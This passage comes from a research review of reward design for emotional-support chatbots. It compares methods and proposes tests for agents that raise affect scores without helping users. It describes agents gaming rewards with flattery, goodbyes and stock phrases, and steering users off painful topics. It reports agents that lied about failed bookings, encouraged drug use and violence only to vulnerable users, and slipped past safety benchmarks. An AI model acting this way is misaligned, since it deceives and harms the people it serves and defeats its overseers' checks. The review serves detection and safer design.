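| Prompt only | 16.9% | 10.3% |
| Imitating recorded supporters | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| PPDP, a planner trained by reinforcement learning | 26.9% | not tested |
| ICL-AIF, feedback from simulated conversations | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| RLFF-ESC | 41.5% | 32.5% |

RLFF-ESC's lead over the next best method is large on ESConv and small on ExTES. GPT-4o, with the same prompt and no further training, succeeded on 30.8% of the ESConv situations. When an untrained model supplied the rewards, RLFF-ESC's success rate fell to 18.5%, so the gain depended on training the reward model on the simulations.

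The absolute success rates mean little because many conversations scored exactly 0.5. Counting those as successes raised every method's rate considerably but left the ranking about the same.

Three annotators with backgrounds in psychology also compared responses on 100 ESConv dialogues, and overall they preferred RLFF-ESC's to ICL-AIF's in 74% of cases. Three others judged whether the user's problem had been solved in 100 dialogues. The critic's judgments matched their majority about as well as their own judgments matched each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 and 0.80 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement). The critic therefore judges transcripts much as trained readers do, but those readers also had only the words to go on. Comparing the critic's judgments with the seekers' own ratings, which ESConv contains, would have been a harder test. The developers acknowledge that they did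 not measure changes in users' emotional intensity.

### RAPO

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Listening to the Echo* that a single score doesn't show an agent what to change in a response. Advice that comes too early and a remark that dismisses the user's feelings might both score 2 out of 5. They also warn that an agent can score well under expert scoring rules by repeating stock sympathy while users lose interest. Their method, RAPO, uses simulated users' reactions to rank responses and to produce written criticism.

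GPT-4o first filters the conversations, keeping only the turns where the supporter's response made a difference to the user. At each of these turns, the agent writes several candidate responses, and a simulator called ESC-Role reacts to each one. A reward model reads all the candidates and reactions together, ranks the candidates and writes a critique of each. The reward is based on the ranking, so, as with the emotion advantage, a reaction that every candidate would have drawn doesn't favor any of them.

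RAPO uses the critiques differently. In an invented example, the lowest-ranked candidate is "You could join a club", the simulated user replies "I've just told you I can't leave the house", and the critique is that the response ignored this. RAPO adds the user's reply and the critique to the agent's input and recomputes the probability of each word in the failed response, which makes "join" less likely. Training then moves the agent's probabilities without the critique towards these corrected ones.

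Ye and colleagues tested RAPO on EmoHarbor, a benchmark that also simulates users and scores agents from 1 to 5. GRPO and CPO in the table are reinforcement-learning baselines.

| Version of Qwen-2.5-7B | Problem resolution | Mood improvement | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.69 | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Imitating ESConv's supporters | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| GRPO | 1.60 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| CPO | 1.76 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
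| RAPO with expert scoring rules in place of user reactions | 1.90 | 1.28 | 2.18 |
| RAPO | 1.86 | 1.26 | 2.27 |

RAPO has the best overall score, but training with it raised the mood improvement score only from 1.21 to 1.26, on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5 scored 3.06 without this training. The version that used expert scoring rules instead of simulated reactions did slightly better on mood and problem resolution, so the table contains no evidence that the reactions helped users' moods. Apart from GPT-5's lead, these gaps are small enough to be noise.

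In the second row, an agent that had learned to talk like ESConv's supporters got the lowest possible score for mood improvement, even though the people who talked to those supporters reported a large fall in distress. ESConv's selection of conversations exaggerates that fall, and a small model may imitate the supporters poorly. Simulated users may also respond to different things than people do.

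Human annotators compared responses in 50 simulated dialogues. They preferred RAPO's response to the one from the version without user reactions in 46% of cases, and to CPO's in 42%. The rest were ties or losses. Ye and colleagues did not test other simulators because training was expensive, and they call the effect of the simulator an open question.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

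The evidence on this is mostly indirect. In the sample conversations from RLFF-ESC, the simulated users recover quickly and cooperate with almost everything. One has slept badly for several nights and has low self-esteem. By their third reply they say the agent's suggestion "sounds like a good idea", by the fourth they feel hopeful, and by the fifth they are grateful for the space to talk. The critic gave this conversation 0.8. Another user's sister is in hospital after a serious accident. In their first reply they already plan to talk to the doctors more often and call a friend. They end by thanking the agent, and the conversation scored 0.55.

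These two examples are successes, and most of the simulated conversations did not reach the goal. Still, neither user rejects a suggestion, as the parent in ESConv who could not make Christmas presents did. The simulator's instructions may partly explain this. They give it an emotion, a type of problem and a short description of the situation, and ask for one short sentence at a time, but they give the user no reason to resist.

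RLVER's characters have more reasons to resist, including solutions that have already failed and responses that annoy them. But each character wants one thing for the whole conversation, whereas many people don't know what they want until they have talked for a while. RLVER's two simulators also show how much a developer can change a simulated user's receptiveness by rewriting the prompt. Without a comparable figure for real people, a developer can't tell whether 52.4% or 33.1% is more realistic.

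All these simulations also end with the conversation, so a reward computed from them can't measure whether relief lasts. They don't cover whether the user lies awake that night, calls a friend or finds that the advice made things worse.

### Habits learned from the simulator

Su and colleagues had already noticed that their film-dialogue bot was easier to push towards anxiety, sadness and disgust, while DialoGPT was easier to push towards joy and hope. They attribute this to the text each had learned from. Huang, Yang and colleagues measured how such differences affect the agent in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (2026).

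One study examined four planners, programs that choose the agent's next strategy (such as asking a question or offering a suggestion) and leave the wording to a language model. Each planner worked on price negotiation, emotional support and persuading people to donate to charity, with GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B or Qwen-32B. The study measured a bias score, which rises as the planner favours particular strategies over those that suit the context, and entropy, which is zero if the planner always picks the same strategy.

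Huang and colleagues found PPDPP and TRIP to be the two most biased planners overall. In emotional support, both had higher bias and lower entropy than a simple prompt with all three models. The effect was largest with LLaMA, where entropy was 1.85 for the prompt, 0.74 for PPDPP and 0.87 for TRIP. With GPT-4.1, the fall in entropy was small. The two planners that search through possible continuations during the conversation, GDPZero and DPDP, were less biased than the prompt.

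If planners settle on a narrow range of strategies because those strategies work better, planners trained on different simulated users should come to prefer the same ones. Huang and colleagues checked this by assigning the three models to the roles of agent, user and critic in all 27 combinations, which gave 324 experiments. They then compared the resulting mixes of strategies on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. In emotional support, similarity was only 0.1 to 0.3 when they changed the model that played the user, but could be as high as 0.8 when they changed the critic. The strategies the agent learned therefore depended mainly on which model played the distressed user.

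Developers usually respond to such worries by varying the simulated users. Wang and colleagues argue that RLVER's wide range of characters and intentions reduces exploitation, though they don't compare it with training on uniform characters. Huang and colleagues tested variety by giving simulated users different personality types and decision-making styles. The bias did not fall and often grew, by 0.05 to 0.97 points, because the planners exploited regular patterns in how each persona behaved. This result may not fully apply to RLVER, whose characters also differ in what they want, but characters played by one model still share that model's habits.

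Using several different models to simulate users is a more promising way to add variety. When Su and colleagues trained a chatbot on two of three simulated users and tested it on the third, its error from the anxiety target was about 0.5, lower than when they trained and tested on the same single simulated user. With real people, though, the chatbot trained on all three had an error of 0.39, hardly better than the untrained chatbot's 0.41.

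Huang and colleagues also added inappropriate strategies to the planners' options and tracked their use over ten rounds of training. Because these strategies worked on simulated users, the planners used them more and more. The planners turned to threats in negotiation and to deception and coercion in persuasion. In emotional support, they increasingly told users what to do and made light of their problems, which goes against basic principles of therapy.

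A designer can check a simulator before training an agent on it. ESConv records what real seekers wrote after each supporter's message, so the simulator could play the same seekers, receive the same messages and write its own replies. The designer could then compare how often the real and simulated seekers accept a suggestion, say thank you or become more positive. A simulator that thanks supporters twice as often as the real seekers did would reward an agent for things that don't work on people. This check covers only the kinds of message that human supporters sent, and a trained agent may soon send others.

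## How agents raise the score without helping, and how to detect it

Some of the responses an agent learns in training exploit the affect reward, raising it without bringing the user relief. The agent does not have to intend to deceive, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely regardless of why they score well.

Researchers have observed some forms of exploitation in agents trained on rewards like these, and others only in text from models never trained on such rewards. Still others are inferences from how the rewards work.

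### The question and the send-off

Suppose a user writes that they dread going home in the evenings, and the agent has two possible responses. The numbers in this example are invented. The original model asks "What happens when you get home?" 90% of the time. This question gets a positive reply 20% of the time and leads to relief 30% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the original model writes "You're stronger than you know. Have a lovely evening!" This gets a positive reply 70% of the time and leads to relief 10% of the time.

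The reward is 1 for a positive reply and 0 for any other, so the expected reward is 0.2 for the question and 0.7 for the send-off. Under a KL penalty with weight c, the best policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/c), where r is its expected reward, and then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. At c = 0.5, the products are 0.9 × exp(0.4) = 1.34 for the question and 0.1 × exp(1.4) = 0.41 for the send-off. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, raises the send-off's probability from 10% to 23%.

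| Policy | Probability of the send-off | Mean score | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.25 | 28.0% |
| c = 2 | 12% | 0.26 | 27.5% |
| c = 0.5 | 23% | 0.32 | 25.4% |
| c = 0.1 | 94% | 0.67 | 11.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the score nearly triples while relief falls by more than half. At c = 0.5, relief falls less, but the fall is much harder to detect. A developer would need about 700 users on each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of confirming the rise in score. Confirming the fall in relief would take about 4,400 on each, and all of them would have to report how they felt.

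Monitoring the policy's KL divergence from the original model doesn't help much either, since it is only 0.07 at c = 0.5. The penalty slows down whatever the reward encourages, good or bad. If the reward were relief itself, c = 0.1 would raise relief from 28% to 29.7%.

The penalty's measured benefit is better language, and people in the live tests of *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* rated bots trained with it above those trained with plain Q-learning. But a warm send-off is already fluent, so the penalty does little to stop the agent from using one more often.

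### Compliments and goodbyes

People usually answer a compliment or a good wish with thanks, however they feel. An agent can therefore get a positive reply almost on demand, and trained agents have done so. One bot trained with plain Q-learning drew "thanks, i appreciate that" with near-nonsense praise. The compliment may have been an accident, because the bot had mostly learned to ask a question and use the maximum length in every message. Its average score for people's reactions was about zero, so the nonsense wasn't earning it a high score.

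A bot with the KL penalty got the same result in better English. It told a user it was glad to see them and happy they weren't alone, and the user replied, "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" The bot then apologised for no reason, and the user wrote, "don't be sorry, you did a good job." A sentiment classifier would probably score both replies as positive, even though the user was comforting the bot in the second.

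Closing the conversation early works in a similar way, and trained agents have done this too. Meta's models trained on users' hearts said "bye" up to four times as often as before. MoEL, an older empathy model that Zhou and colleagues compared with SUPPORTER, never had such a reward but often produced the line "I am glad I could help you". Its conversation-level score was the highest after SUPPORTER's. That score rises with the positivity of the agent's own words, so the line raises it even if the agent hasn't helped. Training an agent on the score would encourage it to repeat the line.

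The simplest test is to recompute the reward without the closing turns, for the agent before and after training. Suppose training increases the average rise in valence between the first and last messages from 0.30 to 0.45, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 when the closing turns are left out. Then nearly all the improvement came from the goodbyes. The developer should also count how many messages the user sends before the goodbye, because an agent that ends conversations early cuts the turns in which the user might have found relief.

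Users may also thank the agent in the middle of a conversation, so a developer should rescore the transcripts with a second classifier, ideally one trained on the GoEmotions labels, which separate gratitude from relief. If training raises gratitude but leaves relief unchanged, the agent has probably learned to prompt thanks. The test can expose this kind of exploitation but can't rule it out, because even a high relief score measures only what the user wrote.

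Filtering out short replies is only a partial safeguard. Pang and colleagues' five-word minimum would exclude the four-word "thanks, i appreciate that" but not the user's seven-word thanks to the KL bot. A designer could instead give no reward for the user's reply to a compliment or a farewell, and leave it to the user to end the conversation.

A gentler version is to give less weight to the beginning and end of a conversation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *COMPEER* when choosing training messages for an emotional-support model, because openings and closings often contain only pleasantries. They sampled messages from a bell curve centred on the middle of the conversation, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its length. In a ten-round conversation, the last round is about a seventh as likely to be chosen as the fifth. A designer could weight valence scores in the same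 way, but this would also discount sincere relief that the user expresses only at the end.

### Cheerfulness that users mirror

People also tend to reply in the tone they are addressed in. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest evidence from a trained agent. Of its eight bots trained on a single reward, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment, not the user's, drew the most favourable reactions but had the lowest quality rating. That bot learned from small talk, so the result doesn't show whether people in distress mirror tone as readily.

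SUPPORTER's wording changed in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues measured how much more positive each model's responses were than the user's messages so far. For all the models, this gap tended to widen and then narrow during the conversation, but after turn 6 SUPPORTER's remained wider than the others'. The researchers intended this, but they warn that an exclamation such as "Come on!", sent while the user is still describing the problem, may make the user resentful and less willing to give useful feedback. They scored transcripts in which users were replying to human supporters, so the results can't show whether real users would have mirrored SUPPORTER's tone or resented it.

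To check what a reward depends on, a developer can replace the agent's response before each user message with a more cheerful one, leave the user's messages unchanged, and recompute the reward. A reward for the user's emotion shouldn't change. SUPPORTER's reward would, because it scores the agent's own words. The test is also useful when a language model rates the user's message after reading the whole conversation, because the agent's cheerfulness may affect the rating.

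This test can't detect mirroring, because a user who mirrors the agent really does write something more positive. To help detect it, both versions of the agent could end each conversation with the same neutral question, "How do things look to you now?", and the developer could score only the answer. If most of the cheerful version's lead disappears, the lead came mostly from its tone.

The matching safeguard is to remove the agent's own sentiment from the reward and compare responses that are about equally positive, so that the agent can't get a higher reward just by sounding more cheerful. This also removes the incentive to encourage users when they would benefit from it, so another part of the reward has to provide that incentive.

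### Stock reassurance

When an agent doesn't know what the user needs, a sentence that suits almost everyone is a safe choice. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues observed that models trained without a reasoning step tended to settle on replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Those models still scored far higher than the original model, so the simulated users cannot have penalized the stock phrases much.

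Wang and colleagues deny that their agents were exploiting the reward. They sampled 30 test conversations during training and found that the best agent's responses became longer only after its emotion scores had risen, which rules out padding but not other shortcuts. The agent also praised users more and more as training went on, and the simulated users' scores, which at first fell after praise, later rose after it.

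Their method for measuring this is a useful test. A language model labels each response with the kinds of support it contains, and the developer averages the change in the user's emotion score after each kind. Early in training, nearly every kind lowered the score on average, and advice lowered it by about four points. Developers who use this method should calculate separate averages for users who want different things. If praise raises the score by about the same amount for all of them, either the simulated users are too easy to please or the agent has found a phrase that reliably raises their scores.

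COMPEER's developers found a related problem in their emotional-support agent, which repeated itself more and more in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a model that judges reasoning and responses, not from an emotion classifier, so the repetition can't be blamed on affect rewards alone. They added a penalty that changes a response's reward r to

r / ((1 + τ × s₁) × (1 + τ × s₂))

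where s₁ is the response's average similarity to the other candidates, s₂ is its average similarity to the conversation so far, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the average length of the candidates.

Suppose τ is 1 and two responses each have a reward of 3. One has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, so its reward falls to 3 / (1.9 × 1.5), or 1.05. The other has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, so its reward falls only to 1.92. This difference gives the agent a reason to vary its responses.

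The formula would favour repetition among bad responses. COMPEER's scoring can give a poor response a negative total, and the formula's division makes that total less negative. With a reward of −3, the repetitive response gets −1.05 and the varied one −1.92. The length term is meant to let the agent say "hello" and "goodbye" without a large penalty, but it would do the same for a set of short stock reassurances.

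A coherence score can also catch stock phrases. SUPPORTER's coherence classifiers should give a low score to a sentence that would fit any conversation. MoEL's coherence with the context was 0.391, compared with 0.710 for BlenderBot-Joint. A developer who looked at coherence alongside positivity would see that MoEL's high positivity came with responses that had little to do with the user.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the coherence rewards from SUPPORTER's training, coherence with the context fell from 0.681 to 0.652, and coherence with the user's next message fell from 0.472 to 0.448. The conversation-level positivity score also fell, from 0.743 to 0.707, so the coherence rewards didn't reduce positivity in this system. The effects are modest, and Zhou and colleagues measured them with the same classifiers that supplied the rewards. A coherent response also isn't necessarily helpful,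 since a line like "You're stronger than you know" fits most sad messages quite well.

### Moving away from the painful subject

If a user's messages become more negative as they describe something painful, an agent can earn a higher reward by steering them away from the subject. It might ask fewer questions, offer a cheerful thought or suggest an activity.

Trained agents have done parts of this. Meta's heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model, and SUPPORTER lost some coherence in moving away from negative topics. It is still an inference that an affect reward makes an agent avoid a user's grief or trauma in particular.

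An experiment on a different task shows how readily an agent learns to change the subject. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting the agent had to book a ticket, but its booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users usually gave a bad rating when the agent mentioned the error. The trained agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never tried, or discourage the user from travelling ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

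When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the agent stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged users from travelling, which was harder to recognise. A support agent that avoids a painful subject by suggesting a walk would be harder still to catch, since the suggestion is not harmful in itself.

Models can also dismiss people's problems without any such training. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, studied positive replies that don't match what a distressed person needs. They collected 366 Reddit posts about relationship tension and general advice, which they called mild concerns, and 379 about grief and stress, which they called severe. For each post they took the highest-ranked human reply and generated another with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. Two trained annotators labelled each reply for three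 faults:

- A *dismissive* reply implies that the user is overreacting.
- A *minimising* reply plays the problem down with generic advice.
- An *unrealistic* reply offers an impractical or idealised solution.

Almajed and ALdayel illustrate the first with a student overwhelmed by homework who gets the reply "Stop overthinking, try taking a deep breath and move on." A reply like this also ends the discussion of the problem, and the student may well answer "ok, thanks".

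The model was dismissive in 15.4% of its replies to severe concerns, compared with 7.0% for humans. It also minimised severe concerns more often, in 33.0% of replies compared with 26.8%. For mild concerns, humans minimised more often, in 56.8% of replies compared with 19.4% for the model. Human replies are therefore not a safe standard, and an agent that learns to imitate popular ones would learn to minimise too.

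These percentages need caution, partly because they are inconsistent. According to Almajed and ALdayel, only 20.0% of the model's replies to severe posts had no fault, so 80% should have at least one, but the three faults together account for at most 48.9%. Agreement between the annotators was also low on severe concerns, where it mattered most, with a kappa for the faults of 0.31 compared with 0.88 on mild concerns. Two careful readers often can't agree whether a reply to a grieving person is too positive, so a developer can't expect a classifier to judge this reliably. The best automatic detector in the study, which combined two language models, had a macro F1 of 0.52.

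The annotators also chose which of the two replies gave more emotional relief. On mild concerns they chose the model's reply 65.8% of the time. On severe concerns they chose the human reply 50.1% of the time, and in 21.3% of cases they thought neither reply gave any relief. The annotators had not written the posts, so they were guessing at the relief a reply would give. Still, a designer who tested an agent only on everyday annoyances would see generic encouragement do well and might not discover how it fares with grief.

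Almajed and ALdayel trained two slightly larger models on human replies that showed either strong or weak emotional reactions. Minimising language was more common after training on strong reactions, reaching 62.1% in one model's replies to mild concerns and 53.4% in the other's replies to severe ones. After training on weak reactions, more replies had no fault. The automatic detector labelled the replies, so the figures are rough. If the pattern is real, a designer can't assume that a more expressive agent takes people's problems more seriously.

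To check whether a support agent raises its score by steering users away from their problems, a developer can identify the most painful thing each user mentions in their first few messages, then look for it later in the conversation. The developer can compare how often the original and trained agents ask about it and how much more their users say about it. If the trained agent's users sound happier but say less about their problem, the agent may be steering them away from it, although some people do want a distraction.

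Rewarding the undiscounted change in the user's emotion score adds no net penalty for a temporary drop while the user explains the problem. But the agent can still skip the explanation, so the designer needs a separate reward for understanding the problem.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Of the settings Williams and colleagues tested, *therapy-talk* is the closest to emotional support. A language model plays a user who tells the agent about a problem, such as the temptation to use drugs, and expresses a strong wish to give in. The agent responds once, and the simulated user rates the response. Some simulated users liked being encouraged to do what they knew was bad for them.

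Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in this setting. They had it talk to the simulated users, marked the conversations with especially high or low ratings as good or bad, and trained the model on those labels. They then repeated the process with the updated model. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage users to take drugs, steal or be violent, give advice on how to do so, and leave out the consequences. Similar training on Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, produced the same kind of harm.

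In a further experiment, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. These 2% had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The agent learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with the other 98%. This still happened when the backgrounds did not say that the user was gullible.

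This kind of targeting is hard to see in average scores. If harmful encouragement raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9 for 2% of users, the average rises by only 0.012.

The evidence comes from a trained agent, but the simulated users rated responses directly, and no classifier scored the emotion in their words. Williams and colleagues also designed some of these users to reward bad advice. They argue that a small minority of real people behaving this way is enough to cause the problem. An affect reward would probably have a similar effect even without explicit ratings, because someone who gets permission to drink is likely to write a happier reply than someone asked to wait until morning.

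Standard safety tests missed the problem. On benchmarks for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and toxic language, the models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored no worse than the original model. When the models targeted 2% of users, their scores no longer differed from the original's. Benchmark prompts contain none of the personal details that set off the behaviour.

Reading the agent's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the harmful behavior either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user. RLVER's best agent also writes out its reasoning before each response, so a caring explanation from it isn't reliable evidence that the response was caring.

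Developers can look for harmful behavior by reading conversations from the situations the agent trained on, starting with those that scored highest. If 100 of 5,000 conversations contain harmful encouragement, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of them. If the encouragement earns some of the highest scores, the top 50 will contain many. The reviewer also needs to see the user's background, because a response that is fine for one person may be dangerous for another.

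The developer can then send the agent the same message from two users who differ in only one trait, as Williams and colleagues did to illustrate how an agent can target certain users. If the agent tells a self-reliant user to call their sponsor but tells a dependent user that a single drink won't hurt, the developer has found the problem without judging either response in isolation.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, one of which was mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy-talk very little, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

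In the other approach, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The versions tested included a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining versions didn't reliably combine their advantages. In therapy-talk, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

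### Scoring from several perspectives

If one score is easy to exploit, a designer can require a response to do well on several. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, built a reward on a psychological account of empathy in which a supporter understands a person, expresses that understanding, and the person takes it in. The agent first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a response. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, gives four scores, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

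- *Resonation* is how well the analysis identifies the user's feelings, their causes and the needs behind them.
- *Expression* is how well the response conveys that understanding.
- *Reception* is how much better the response would probably make the user feel.
- The *bystander* score is how clear, relevant and free of flattery the response is to an outsider.

The reward is

3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 × (bystander − 1)

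The first part is the harmonic mean, which any low score pulls down strongly. The second part is zero when the bystander score is perfect and negative otherwise.

In an invented example, the agent from the start of the section can again either ask its question or send the user off warmly. The question scores 0.75 for resonation, 0.75 for expression and 0.5 for reception. The send-off scores 0.25, 1 and 1, because the agent sounds lovely but hasn't understood the problem. The send-off has the higher ordinary average, 0.75 to 0.67, but the question has the higher harmonic mean, 0.64 to 0.50. If the bystander gives the question 1 and marks the send-off down to 0.5 for flattery, multiplying by these scores gives final rewards of 0.64 and 0.25.

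An agent can get around this because resonation depends on the analysis, which the user never sees. Suppose the agent writes a perceptive analysis, which scores 0.75, and then sends the same warm goodbye. The harmonic mean rises to 0.90 and the reward to 0.65, slightly more than the reward for the question. The expression score is supposed to prevent this by checking whether the response fits the user's feelings, so the safeguard depends on how accurate that judgement is.

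Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 situations based on EmpatheticDialogues and tested it on EQ-Bench3, a set of difficult social situations in which a language model judges the responses. The table gives some of the scores. The overall score is out of 100 and the others are out of 20. "Social judgement" is the benchmark's measure of practical emotional intelligence.

| Version | Warmth | Depth of insight | Social judgement | Overall |
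|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 60.1 |
| PERM | 12.7 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| PERM without resonation | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 62.3 |
| PERM without expression | 12.1 | 13.7 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| PERM without reception | 11.7 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 65.6 |
| PERM without the bystander | 13.1 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

The last row is the most useful for a designer worried about exploitation. Without the bystander, the agent became warmer but showed worse social judgement. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the agent overdoing its empathy to please the judge. The changes are 0.4 and 0.9 points out of 20, so they may partly be noise, but they are in the direction we would expect from exploitation.

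The reception score is the part of PERM closest to an affect reward, since it estimates how the user would feel. Removing it reduced PERM's 6.5-point gain by only 1.0 point, while removing resonation reduced it by 4.3. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from rewarding the agent for understanding the person, and much less from rewarding it for predicted good feelings.

Wang and colleagues also tried Partner, an earlier method whose reward depends only on the agent's words. It raised warmth from 10.4 to 11.2 but lowered the overall score from 60.1 to 59.7, so the agent sounded more caring but was no better overall. RLVER's released model scored 61.8 overall, although it was trained on different data.

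Sixty-eight people then compared responses from different models. On situations from EmpatheticDialogues, they preferred PERM for empathy 62.5% of the time over the original model and 50% of the time over a model trained with a general-purpose reward model. On the harder EQ-Bench3 situations, these figures were 68.8% and 66.7%. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points. People preferred PERM's responses in many cases, but they were not reporting a change in their own distress.

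PERM's training also stops after one response, so a warm goodbye that ends a conversation which might have helped the user two turns later is penalized only if the judge marks down the goodbye itself. Wang and colleagues name longer conversations as future work.

Language models are also unreliable judges of supportive responses. In COMPEER, trained annotators compared pairs of responses and decided which was better, or whether both were good or neither was acceptable. GPT-4o matched their judgements 52% of the time, and a smaller model that Wang and colleagues had trained for the task reached 61%. In PERM, one model supplies all four scores, so a response that misleads it about the user's feelings may raise several scores at once. Using different models for different perspectives would make this less likely.

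## Whether the inferred emotion tracks relief

An affect reward can bring relief only if the score follows what users feel as they write, feeling better at that moment is associated with less distress later, and both remain true after developers train an agent to raise the score. There is a good deal of evidence on how users' words relate to their feelings, some on how those feelings relate to later distress, and very little on the effect of training.

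### From words to feelings

Most emotion classifiers learn from labels chosen by a text's readers, not its writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often readers and writers agree. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked every emotion their own posts expressed, using the 27 emotions from GoEmotions plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post, and so did five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

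The models had a macro F1 of 0.40 when scored against the writers' labels. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely helped. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad emotions, the scores rose only to 0.54, 0.47 and 0.45, respectively.

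These figures overstate the problem for an affect reward, which needs only valence. Many errors were between neighbouring emotions such as joy and excitement, which would give an agent about the same reward. But relief was among the hardest emotions for every kind of reader to recognise, while gratitude was easy when the writer used a phrase such as "thank you". A scorer that made the same errors would often miss a user's relief, though it would reliably detect politeness.

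Writers also marked their posts as neutral more often than the models did, 6.3% of the time compared with 0.1%. Some of these contained emotional wording, but their writers didn't think the posts expressed any emotion.

A second language model is a weak check on the first, because both can give the same wrong answer about the person. The models agreed with one another more than the human readers agreed among themselves, but their agreement with the writers was only low to fair.

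The writers' labels are also an imperfect record of what they felt. The posts were between a day and a year old, and Li and colleagues asked which emotions a post expressed, which may differ from what the writer felt while typing. They judged that about 9% of the labels could not reasonably fit the post. A support chat also gives a reader more context than a single post does.

### Happiness after a chat

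Heffner and colleagues asked people directly how they felt. Besides the 334 people who chatted with GPT-4, they recruited 193 who wrote journal entries. Each chat was on a randomly chosen topic and lasted about five minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be empathic and therapeutic. The journalers wrote for about a minute on each topic. After every conversation or entry, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

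People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the 12 topics, and the difference was largest for painful topics such as guilt and depression. The chatters' opening messages were about as long and as positive as the journal entries, which suggests that the difference came from the rest of the conversation.

The sentiment scores predicted these ratings. In a regression that included both speakers, each extra point of user sentiment (out of 10) was associated with 1.19 more points of happiness, and each extra point of chatbot sentiment with 0.94 more. If these coefficients are in the scales' own units, as the other regressions suggest, a user whose messages score 7 instead of 2 would be about 6 points happier out of 100.

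Heffner and colleagues also built a model from what they call sentiment prediction errors, meaning how far each message departs from what one would expect. They took the expected sentiment of the first message to be neutral, or 5, and that of every later message to be the sentiment of the first. Their fitted weights give

happiness = constant + 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

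where "middle" is the average of the messages in between. Collecting the terms gives

happiness = constant + 0.68 × first + 0.55 × middle + 0.97 × last

The last message therefore has the largest weight of the three, which gives some support to rewards that depend on it. But the weight is small in practice. If an agent raises the score of a user's last message from 2 to 7 and changes nothing else, the model predicts 4.9 more points of happiness, and its typical error is 23 points.

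An error that large makes the score nearly useless for judging one conversation, though its average over many could still be informative. Averaging over 500 conversations would shrink random errors of 23 points to about 1 point, but it wouldn't reduce systematic errors.

### What the 0.47 correlation means

Heffner and colleagues then applied the model to the 193 journalers, whose data they had not used to fit it. The journalers' predicted and actual average happiness correlated at 0.47, so the model accounted for about 22% of the variation in average happiness between them.

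This result is a weaker test than it looks, because a journal entry has no later messages and the prediction uses only the first term, 2.20 × (entry − 5). Multiplying every entry's score by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. The 0.47 is therefore the correlation between how positive a person's entries were on average and how happy that person was on average, and any positive weight would give the same value.

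The correlation also compares different people. Everyone in the journaling group wrote about the same topics, so much of the correlation probably comes from lasting differences in mood, with more cheerful people writing more cheerful entries. People with more symptoms of depression reported less happiness throughout, by about 11 points for each standard deviation of symptoms. An agent needs a measure of whether a particular person feels better than they did ten minutes ago.

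Other studies have found both stronger and weaker links. *The valence of client and therapist language reflects symptom changes* (Vartiainen, Hull and Nook, 2026) reports that correlations between the sentiment of people's language and other measures of their emotion range from 0.07 to 0.73 across datasets, and that some studies found no relationship between sentiment and emotional experience. The link may be fairly strong in therapy. *The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Eberhardt and colleagues that found high correlations between a two-label classifier's output and the negative emotion that clients and therapists reported.

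### Whose mood the user's words reflect

In the chats Heffner and colleagues studied, the chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases. Users whose messages averaged 2 out of 10 for positivity got responses averaging about 5.1, and users whose messages averaged 8 got responses averaging about 8.6.

The sentiment of a user's message also depended on the chatbot's previous message and the user's own. The chatbot's message accounted for 46% of the variation that the two explained together on positive topics and 69% on negative topics. Users' sentiment on negative topics rose by nearly a point with each exchange.

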